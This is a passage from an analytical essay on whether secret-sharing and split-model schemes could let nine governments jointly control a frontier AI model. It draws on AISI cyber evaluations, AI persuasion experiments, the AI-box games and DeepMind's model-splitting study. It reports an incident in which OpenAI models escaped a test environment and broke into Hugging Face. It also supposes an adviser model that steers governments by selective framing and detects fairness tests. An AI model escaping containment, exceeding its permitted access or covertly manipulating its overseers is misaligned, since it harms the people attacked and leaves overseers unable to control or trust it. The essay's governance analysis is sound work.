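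Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could no longer measure them properly. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could generate. AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Zero Energy, the main new result from the last three months of 2026, doesn't give a doubling time. In December, AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down. The 4.7-month doubling time is therefore probably too long for the newest models, but nobody can say by how much.

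### The gap between leaders and followers

No one knows how far apart the nine founders would be. Open-weight models give a rough upper limit on the gap, because any government with enough chips can download and run one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two of them trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, matched models released 4 months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a model released just under 7 months earlier, though AISI puts less weight on that comparison.

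A lag in months doesn't say much until it is set against the pace of progress. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every d months, a party that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long:

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5 times |
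| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times | 256 times |

On these figures, the open models may not have narrowed the gap at all. A lag of 6 to 10 months at the slower pace corresponds to a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.4, and a lag of 4 to 7 months at the faster pace corresponds to about 1.8 to 2.8. The bottom row is closer to the case of a government that insists on building everything itself and falls two years behind.

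Some tests show a much wider gap than the two- or threefold difference in task length. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined the open-weight model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and finished one attempt in ten.

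The Zero Energy results show an even starker difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, while GPT-6 Astra, from the same developer and only months newer, got in every time. Against a particular system, a lead of a few months can raise the chance of breaking in from zero to near certainty.

A threshold magnifies this difference. Suppose the US makes one attempt on each of its eight partners and needs five shares. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, its chances are:

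| Chance of breaking into one government | Chance of getting at least five shares |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.5% |

The first three rates match those of Kimi K3, the first Mythos and the later Mythos on The Last Ones. A real government should be harder to break into than that network, so the table only illustrates how the odds change. Doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% multiplies the chance of defeating the threshold by ten.

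The table also assumes that an attacker cannot try again after a failed attempt. If an attacker with a 10% success rate can try each government ten times without anyone noticing, its chance of getting five shares rises from 0.04% to about 71%. Those eighty runs would cost about $13,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, so money would not be an obstacle. Time would not be one either, since five runs of 15.4 hours, one after another, take a little over three days, well within even a monthly refresh of the shares. Catching failed attempts and telling the other keyholders at once may therefore protect the shares more than a modest reduction in the lead.

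Open models are an imperfect upper limit because AISI counts from release dates, which leaves out any better model that a leading party has not released. Developers might also stop publishing their weights. The NCSC currently expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, so a founder with enough chips would not have to stay at GPT-5.6 Sol's level for long. The leading party would have advanced further by then, but it would have lost the advantage it had in December 2026.

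### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, some of OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible. The company attributed it to an automated system running an unidentified AI model, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Hugging Face could not tell whether this was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. It found out five days later, when OpenAI published the answer.

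The defence eventually worked, which supports Haigh's caution about networks with nobody watching. But this is only one case, and a public website is a very different target from a vault built to hold one share.

Hugging Face's security team also had trouble getting help from AI. When it gave the evidence to commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained malicious commands, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead. OpenMined uses the episode to promote its own approach to access control, but the problem it describes is real. A co-keyholder that rents its AI from the leading party could be blocked from using it to analyze logs when it needs to. A weaker model on its own machines would then be more useful.

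Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, which may be the most awkward fact for a treaty. If agents from an American laboratory broke into the Dutch government's share store, Washington could say, perhaps truthfully, that a test had gone wrong. The Dutch would have to decide whether to treat the break-in as a breach of the treaty. They might also not know who was responsible for several days, as happened to Hugging Face, and the five runs would take less time than that.

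### Attacks on governments

On 27 November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions reported disruption to its online services, which turned out to be caused by a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government hasn't named the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his assessment isn't a completed forensic finding. The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission. Britain and Canada would be founding members of the nine-country project.

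Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise could come from better reporting. The NCSC says the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. As far as anyone has established, most of these attackers were not using anything close to a leading party's best model, so the reports are better evidence of how exposed governments are than of how large a lead could become.

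In June 2026 Andrea Miotti wrote in the online magazine Persuasion that General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command, had confirmed that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ..." Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. The essay does not say when or where Rudd said this, and the quotation is unconfirmed.

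Even if the quotation is genuine, it omits the most important detail, which is whether Mythos started inside the systems, as it did in The Last Ones, or outside them. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the starting point affects what the result means for a share stored offline. Without that detail, the claim adds nothing reliable to AISI's measurements.

### Whether repair keeps pace

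Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Co-keyholders can search their own software before they use it and repair what they find, so an attacker has to find something they missed. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances from recent models, and Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

The danger to a co-keyholder comes from flaws that only the leading party's AI can find. Suppose the approval software has 40 exploitable flaws, and a partner's weaker model finds 36 of them. The leading party needs only one of the remaining four. If the partner's model lags by 4 to 7 months, the leading party might have that long to use them before the partner finds them.

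Access to the leader's model would close that window, but the leader decides who gets it. Miotti writes in the same Persuasion essay that after Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. Under a rule like that, the eight other founders would lose the best tool for checking their own defences.

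Open models make up for some of this by being cheap. A long run on The Last Ones cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro it cost an estimated $46 and $1.19. A government could afford to check every version of a small program thousands of times. Repeated checks would catch flaws that a weak model finds only occasionally, but not flaws it cannot recognise at all.

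After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the repair and install it everywhere. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take systems offline if they can't be repaired or monitored. Many organisations are far from meeting that standard. In its annual report, the agency blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, and 80 of them were nationally significant.

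Some repairs take years even when the fix is known, such as replacing older public-key encryption in US federal systems or fixing enclave flaws that require new chips. A 2026 executive order moved the deadline for replacing the encryption from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. For systems that owners can't fix at once, the NSA recommends isolation and monitoring (CBS News).

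These examples suggest that ordinary organisations are falling behind in repairing flaws, but the evidence is indirect. The British figures count attacks and do not measure how quickly anyone fixes a flaw. A nine-country project also differs from an ordinary organisation because it could start with new equipment, run very little software and employ people whose only job is to keep that software up to date.

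### Verified software and offline shares

Co-keyholders can avoid part of this race by using software that engineers have proved correct. A mathematical proof covers every input the program could receive, not just those somebody thought to test, and can rule out whole classes of error, such as those that let an outsider overwrite the program's memory. Like Shamir's proof, it doesn't assume that the attacker's intelligence is limited.

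Proofs of this kind take a lot of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published one for seL4, the small core of an operating system. It covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. A program that collects nine approvals and counts to six could be smaller than seL4, so a group of governments could produce such a proof for it, but not for a language model and its supporting software.

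AI could make proofs much less work to write, and the co-keyholders can safely use the leading party's AI for this. A short, simple program can check a finished proof step by step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. If the same AI judged a model update, the co-keyholders would have to take its word. They would still have to write the specification themselves, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, even if the specification is wrong. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, an assumption that TEE.fail and DDRop broke for enclaves.

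Shares can be kept offline. A share of the key can be written on a slip of paper, and a share of the weights can be stored on a drive in a safe. The AISI models began with a network connection to their target, and no test result suggests that they could reach a share without one.

The share does have to come out of storage occasionally. The founders need computers to create, refresh and combine their shares, and an attacker can tamper with those computers long before the day they are used. If each quarterly refresh takes one day, the shares are exposed for four days a year, or about 1% of the time. That is far less exposure than a share on a connected server would have, and it gives inspectors only a few machines and dates to concentrate on.

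Keeping shares offline protects only the stored weights. Once the founders run the model, the machines that answer requests and the systems that collect approvals for each update have to be connected to a network. A lead in security would be most useful to the US on those connected systems.

In the NCSC's report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, remote access services, deceptive messages or the misuse of valid accounts. A sealed vault has no public-facing applications or remote access, so it removes the first two. The other two depend on people, and every founder needs at least a few officials who can open the safe.

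## Persuading the other keyholders: experiments with AI and human gatekeepers

An official whom a partner persuades to open the safe hands over a genuine share. Shamir's proof guarantees only that too few shares reveal nothing about the secret, so it no longer helps once six governments have agreed. Signatures and enclaves can establish that enough keyholders consented, but not whether they had good reason to. Unlike Bybit's signers, a persuaded government has read the real request and wants to grant it.

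To decrypt the weights, the US would have to persuade five of the other eight founders. Nobody has run a persuasion experiment on governments. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems argued with members of the public, and from a few games, first played in 2002, in which one person took the role of a captive AI and another the role of its guard.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

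*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with support from AISI. 6,923 paid participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were writing to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, their partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

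The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations trying to win over strangers. The experts could research the issues in advance, and the debaters competed for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, a conversation with an AI moved opinions about 14 points further than the control conversation. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9, and no individual human outdid them. The researchers then coached debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. The coached debaters were still less persuasive than the AI, but by a smaller margin.

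| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The third row suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. When limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

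In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

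These effects mostly faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on how much they donated.

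### What makes an AI persuasive

A lead in general capability may give only a small advantage in persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different further training differed by 3.5 points.

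Giving models personal details, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average. Of eight strategies, telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. In those conditions the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

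A model also doesn't have to be at the frontier to persuade well. The researchers built a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Any of the nine founders could therefore afford a good AI advocate, including one that argues for refusing.

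The topic also seems to matter. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes separate experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which conversations about the 2024 US presidential candidates moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had an effect of more than 10 points, possibly because people had firmer views on Donald Trump than on psychedelics. A request to unlock an AI model for some technical purpose is probably more like the ballot measure.

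Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes an AI more persuasive. In the 2025 British experiments, talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

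### Five consents out of eight

None of these experiments measured the probability that a government would consent, and a 14-point shift on a scale can't be converted into that probability. The threshold arithmetic can still show how much depends on it.

Suppose the US persuades each government with probability p, and the governments decide independently. The chance that at least five of the eight consent is the sum of C(8,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8−k) for k from 5 to 8, where C(8,k) is the number of ways to choose k governments out of eight. The last column gives the chance if all eight follow the same adviser.

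| Chance of persuading one government | Eight independent decisions | All eight follow one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 36% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |

When each government is hard to persuade, the threshold makes the group much harder still, but only if the governments judge separately. At 20%, a shared adviser makes success about twenty times as likely. Even if only four of the eight share an adviser and the others think for themselves, the chance is 12%. Governments that receive the same briefing or rely on the same test results are in a similar position, however many officials read them. (At 80%, the shared adviser works in the founders' favour, because one sceptic can save them all.)

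MacAskill's note for Forethought recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach the US, to gain bargaining power. If the coalition later voted as a bloc, though, its members could be easier to persuade, since the US would have only one decision to win. The bloc would have to give in to only 1% of bad requests to do as well as eight governments that decide independently and each give in to 20%. Sharing evidence but voting separately might preserve most of the benefit.

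Repeated requests weaken the threshold too. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, as in the table's first row (1.04% before rounding), fifty independent attempts, or about one a week for a year, have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a government that has refused ten times may be firmly opposed, or may be tired of refusing and more likely to agree.

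### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep such an AI in a sealed computer and talk to it only by text. They were sure they could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private online chat of at least two hours, and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, $10 if they hadn't released him by then. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake in the second game. According to accounts from the time, both let him out.

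The players had agreed to reveal only the result. When someone on a mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that readers would only tell themselves they wouldn't have been convinced. He later played three more games for higher stakes and won one and lost two, according to a statement reproduced in the online article *AI-box experiment*.

Three wins in five games prove very little, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with any success rate from about 15% to 95%. If eight governments each decided independently and consented at a rate in that range, the chance that at least five would consent could be anywhere from 0.3% to almost 100%. The gatekeepers were also volunteers with little to lose. Because the conversations are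 secret, nobody else can examine what convinced them or rule out that one gave in to make others take the danger seriously.

The rules he wrote down after the second game also exclude most of what protects a keyholder:

- A gatekeeper who wants a week to think doesn't get one, because the AI player can announce that the week has passed.
- The gatekeeper has sole power over the decision and can't consult real friends.
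- If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has offered, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test turns out.

Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI would have to convince most of a committee of gatekeepers, but said he had no time to run it. That game would have been much closer to a six-of-nine rule.

In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a game forum, a participant called Arenamontanus compares the AI to a prisoner. Plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way, because a jail has rules and people who check each other's decisions. A government can have similar safeguards. Suppose the US has a 50% chance of persuading any one official, and consent requires three officials in each country. If the officials judge independently, the chance of persuading that government falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the chance of getting five consents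 falls from 36% to about 0.1%. As with governments, officials in a ministry who rely on the same briefings may not judge independently.

### From survey participants to governments

Officials who decide on decryption would have instructions from their capitals, expert staff and weeks to think. The participants in the 2026 experiments had about a quarter of an hour and nobody to ask. They had also chosen to take part and could lose at most £1.

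The AI's advantage in these experiments may disappear when people have more time. The debaters lost mainly because they could type only about fifty words while the AI produced nearly three hundred. Diplomats can send a forty-page memorandum, and the ministry that receives it can take a fortnight to reply. An AI might still write a better memorandum than a human team could, but we can't tell from these experiments how much better. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that the results may not carry over to speech or to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

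Other differences favour the leading party. It could spend years trying to persuade the same few dozen officials, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing. It would know more than its partners about the model they were discussing, so they would find many of its claims hard to check. Its AI would also be newer than the models in the experiments, which are older than the ones that took over Zero Energy.

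The fading of the effect offers limited protection because decryption is irreversible. The US needs five governments to agree on just one day, and if they change their minds later, the weights will already have been decrypted. It also doesn't need to change any government's deepest convictions. If careful argument raised each government's chance of agreeing from 50% to 60%, the chance of getting at least five consents would rise from 36% to 59%.

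It therefore seems unlikely that today's AI systems could persuade five prepared governments to accept something they firmly opposed. A more realistic danger is a request on which several of them were already undecided, and many such requests would come up over a decade or more.

### Good arguments and deceptive ones

A threshold is meant to let keyholders approve requests as well as refuse them. Suppose the US asks to decrypt the weights so that the model can design a vaccine during an epidemic. The mathematics of the key is the same whether or not the request is justified. The epidemic might be invented. It might be real, but the US might not disclose that a weaker model already running could design the vaccine. Or the epidemic might be real and the locked model might be the best hope of stopping it, in which case the founders ought to agree.

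A reasonable test is whether a government would still have consented if it had known everything relevant that the proposer knew. The request that hides the weaker model fails this test even if every sentence in it is true. Fact-checking alone would therefore miss some of the most effective deception, which consists of choosing what to mention. (Consent out of fear of a stronger partner is a matter of bargaining power and needs other remedies.)

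The founders can't rely on their own sense of being misled. In the 2026 experiments, participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones.

An honest proposer probably loses little by sticking to the truth, though. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The founders could therefore require a source for every factual claim, and treat a knowingly false one as a breach of the treaty, without weakening a good case much.

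The founders could also decide in advance to refuse everything, as a stubborn gatekeeper might. This would defeat any persuader, but they would also give up the vaccine. A government that had paid for a share of the project might not keep to the policy for long.

### Advice from the leading party's AI

A busy ministry would probably ask an AI to summarise a long request, check its claims and suggest a reply. That AI might well be the shared model, since one of the project's aims in MacAskill's draft treaty, according to Forethought, is to improve how groups reason and make decisions.

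If at least five founders use a model that the US controls, the "one adviser" column of the table applies to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to the most persuasive AI would not prevent this, because its supplier can still decide which positions it will argue for. The model could influence the founders without lying, by ranking the risks in a convenient order or leaving out an alternative. Because each government would receive differently worded advice, the eight might believe they had reached the same view separately.

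The co-keyholders can easily check a software proof, whoever wrote it, but they have no similarly easy way to check advice on whether to consent. They could ask the model about the same request with the countries' names swapped and see whether its answer changes, but a model trained to favour its maker might detect the test.

It would be safer for each founder to run its own adviser on its own machines, using models from different developers. If all eight picked the same open model because it was the best available, they would again share the same blind spots. These advisers would lag behind the leading party's AI. The result with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that even a much weaker model could argue forcefully against a request, but noticing a technical trick is a different skill and may depend far more on general capability.

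### Rules for making requests

The founders could also set rules for how anyone asks for consent. The evidence for these rules is indirect, since no experiment has tested them on officials.

The US would make its case in writing instead of conversation, sending all eight governments the same document of limited length and making no private approaches. In the 2025 British experiments, a fixed message had roughly a third less effect than a conversation. Using one text would also stop the US from giving two governments contradictory reasons. This would be hard to enforce, because allied officials talk to each other all the time.

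A month's waiting period between the last discussion and the vote might remove more than half of whatever effect came from the conversation alone. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and in the 2026 experiments about 15% remained after five to ten months. The waiting period works only if the proposer stays silent throughout, since another conversation could restore the effect.

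Before learning how the others voted, each government would write down which claims its decision rests on and who checked them. Publishing these reasons would let outside experts find mistakes. If the details are secret, the governments could instead share their reasons with each other and allow a few days for anyone to withdraw consent. If several governments gave the same reasons in similar words, that would be grounds for checking where they got them.

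Suppose the US is limited to one request a quarter, and each government has a 20% chance of consenting each time. Over a year, the US has about a 4% chance of getting five consents at once. But if consents stay valid after a failed request, the US can collect them one by one, and its chance rises to 57%. Every failed request should therefore cancel all the consents it received.

Any delay needs an exception for emergencies, and a party that wants the weights would have a reason to claim an emergency. The founders could limit the exception to steps they can reverse, such as letting the model run for a week in a data centre outside the proposer's territory. A proposer who really needs a vaccine could accept such a run, and decryption would still have to wait.

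## Training a replacement: DeepMind's split-model experiment and the cost of going alone

If four governments keep refusing and the US can't get their shares, it can still try to build the model again. It needs data, chips, staff and time for that, but nobody's consent. It needs fewer of these resources if shared control has already left it with part of a working model.

In 2018, Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured how much such a part is worth. Their paper, *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, proposed that parties share control of a neural network by holding different layers. In their example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the result to Bob. Bob finishes the calculation, works out how wrong the answer was, and sends back the corrections for Alice's layer. Neither can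 run or train the model alone, and the arrangement adds little overhead to ordinary training.

Unlike one of Shamir's shares, each party's layers are a working piece of the model. If Bob leaves with his layers, he only has to replace Alice's.

### Model completion

Martic and colleagues call Bob's task model completion. He has some of the trained weights and all the training data (or the simulator in which the model learned), and he has to get back to the original performance. The hardness of the task is a fraction:

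hardness = expected cost of completing the model ÷ cost of the original training, using the fastest known method.

A hardness of 0 means that Bob can replace the missing layer without any training, and a hardness of 1 means that his layers don't help him. Hardness can't exceed 1, because Bob can always discard his layers and train from scratch.

The team trained five systems, reset one layer of each to random numbers, and counted the training steps needed to recover. They tried several methods, mainly retraining either the whole network or only the reset layer. The table gives the median for the better of these two methods, and the ranges cover the layers they reset.

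| System | Task | Cost of full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognising objects in photographs | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Recognising objects in photographs | 34–36% |
| A3C | Atari video games | 11–66% |
| Rainbow | Atari video games | 70–71%, or 39–52% with saved experience |
| IMPALA | Three-dimensional games | 39–51% |

Martic and colleagues sum this up as roughly 40% of the original cost in many settings.

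Partial recovery often took much less training. Getting AlexNet 80% of the way from its untrained to its best performance took 8% to 22% of the training originally needed to get that far, and for ResNet50 it took at most 8%. Because each level of recovery is compared with the original training needed to reach that same level, partial recovery can sometimes take a higher percentage than full recovery. This happened when AlexNet was brought 90% of the way, which took 50%.

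The number of missing parameters hardly mattered. AlexNet's largest layer has 480 times as many parameters as its smallest, but replacing it took 41% of the original training, compared with 39% for the smallest. A government therefore could not make itself harder to replace just by holding a bigger piece. Position mattered more in some networks. In A3C, replacing the layer closest to the input took 66%, while replacing one of the output layers took 11%. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, a 2024 paper on models installed on customers' own machines, found a similar asymmetry in distillation, which means training a new model to imitate another's answers. Withholding the bottom layers hindered distillation much more than withholding the top ones.

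The game-playing systems were generally harder to complete because they learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. A system with a damaged layer plays badly, so it stops producing the good games it needs to learn from. When the team let Rainbow keep its record of the last million moves before the reset, the retraining it needed fell from about 70% to between 39% and 52%. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning too. In the nine-country project, the US would run the data centres and could keep logs of everything the shared model did, which might similarly reduce the training the US needed to replace the missing parts.

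### Why 40% is an upper bound

Martic and colleagues warn that their figures are only upper bounds and that much faster methods probably exist. An attacker might also have saved the intermediate results the parties exchanged, or slipped its own examples into the training data.

The published settings suggest that a faster method might not be hard to find. Engineers reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, in a few steps during training, and performance often jumps after each reduction. For AlexNet, the first reduction came after 60,000 batches of images in the original run and after 30,000 in the retraining. Reaching 90% recovery took half as many batches as in the original run for every layer, so that figure probably reflects the timetable more than anything about the layers. The timetable could also explain why full recovery took 40% as many. The second reduction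 in the retraining came at 45,000 batches, while the last reduction in the original run came at 105,000 and the run ended at 120,000. If the original network peaked between those last two points, 45,000 batches is 38% to 43% of the number it needed to peak.

An earlier reduction might therefore have brought the 40% down. But a new network might also have learned faster on the new timetable, in which case the saved layers would account for less of the speedup. The value of a head start could be higher or lower than the experiment suggests.

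It also tested only the case where the attacker is missing one layer or one block of layers. That resembles a design in which the US runs most of the model and its partners keep a few layers abroad. If nine governments each held a ninth of the layers, a defector would be missing eight-ninths of the model, and its head start would presumably be much smaller.

### Language models

Few researchers had followed up the idea by 2024, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. The closest later experiment comes from Pluralis Research, which works on training models across computers with many owners. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a participant from collecting every layer by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

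Their defence resembles refreshing the shares of a secret. Suppose one party's layer produces 6 and the next party's layer multiplies it by 2, giving 12. The parties can change their layers so that the first produces 30 and the second multiplies by 0.4. The answer is still 12, but a thief who combines the old first layer with the new second one gets 2.4. The real method does this with random grids of numbers wherever one party's layers meet another's. Repeating it every 30 seconds slowed a small language model by about 3%.

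Long and colleagues then tested what a thief could do with all the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, if the layers were taken at different moments. The mismatched model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a fixed standard took roughly 60% of the computing power needed to reach that standard from scratch. The standard was modest, only a little better than what versions of GPT-2 achieved elsewhere in the paper, although the two aren't strictly comparable.

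The 60% also depends on assumptions that would not hold in the nine-country project. Long and colleagues assume that no participant owns more than a small fraction of the machines. An owner with half of them, as the US would have, might easily hold every layer at the same moment, when all the layers match. An attacker who can send the same input through the model at two different times can also work out the mismatch with ordinary algebra and almost no computation. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent, but whoever manages the data centres is in the best position to do it.

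Research on shrinking language models gives a rough idea of what partial recovery would restore. Engineers remove whole layers, join up the rest and retrain briefly. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, published in 2024, reports that this returns a model's ability to predict the next word to nearly its original level. But that is a lenient test. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, a 2026 study limited to a single chip, retraining recovered up to 90% of the original performance on classification tasks but much less on tasks that require written reasoning, such as mathematics.

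*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) found the same unevenness in four small models. Removing two of the sixteen blocks of layers in Llama-3.2-1B left it with 43% of its score for following instructions and 7% of its score for mathematics, and it could no longer call other programs. Mathematics was also slow to recover during retraining. These studies didn't replace the missing layers, whereas the DeepMind team put in a new one, and their retraining budgets were tiny, so they don't show what a government could recover. They do suggest that a half-completed model would sound fluent well before it could do difficult research.

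### Why layers can't replace secret shares

The founders could copy pieces of the model so that any six of the nine parties would be enough, but they would lose most of the protection.

Suppose the nine countries cut the model into 126 pieces, one for every possible group of five countries, and give each piece to the four countries outside that group. Any six countries would then have every piece between them, and any five would lack exactly one. But each country would hold 56 pieces, or 44% of the model, and five countries together would be missing less than 1% of it. When Dhoka and colleagues removed one of Llama's sixteen blocks without retraining the model, it kept at least 75% of every ability except mathematics, which fell to 35%. A much larger model missing one piece in 126 would probably lose less, so five governments could run it without the missing piece.

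With secret sharing, five shares reveal nothing about the weights, so five governments get no head start on training a replacement, and the hardness of completion is exactly 1. But no way of dividing a model can make replacing it cost more than a new training run.

### A falling price

Each year, better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this improvement a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Let C be the computing power used to train the shared model. If efficiency triples every year, training an equivalent model from scratch takes C/3 after one year and C/9 after two. A party that can complete the old model with 40% of that computing power needs about 0.13C after one year and 0.04C after two.

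That assumes the improvements work equally well on an old, incomplete model. Some would not, because the saved layers may not fit a new design. If the party had to complete the model with the old methods, it would still need 0.4C, and after about ten months a fresh start would need less. A head start from stolen layers may therefore help for only about a year.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Other estimates differ, and the differences compound:

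| Estimate | Improvement per year | Cost from scratch after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of a published range | 2 times | 0.25C | 0.03C |
| 3,360-fold over about a decade | 2.3 times | 0.20C | 0.02C |
| Usual central figure | 3 times | 0.11C | 0.004C |
| High end of a published range | 6 times | 0.03C | 0.0001C |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the range of two to six. The 3,360-fold estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tested which past improvements saved computing power. That estimate is well below the 22,000-fold figure from Ho's team for the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on one scale and got estimates higher than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it.

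Progress is also less steady than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains also depend on scale. For very small training runs, methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. So the party with the most chips probably benefits most from better methods. The founders also can't count on a steady threefold decline, and might see little change for several years and then a sudden drop.

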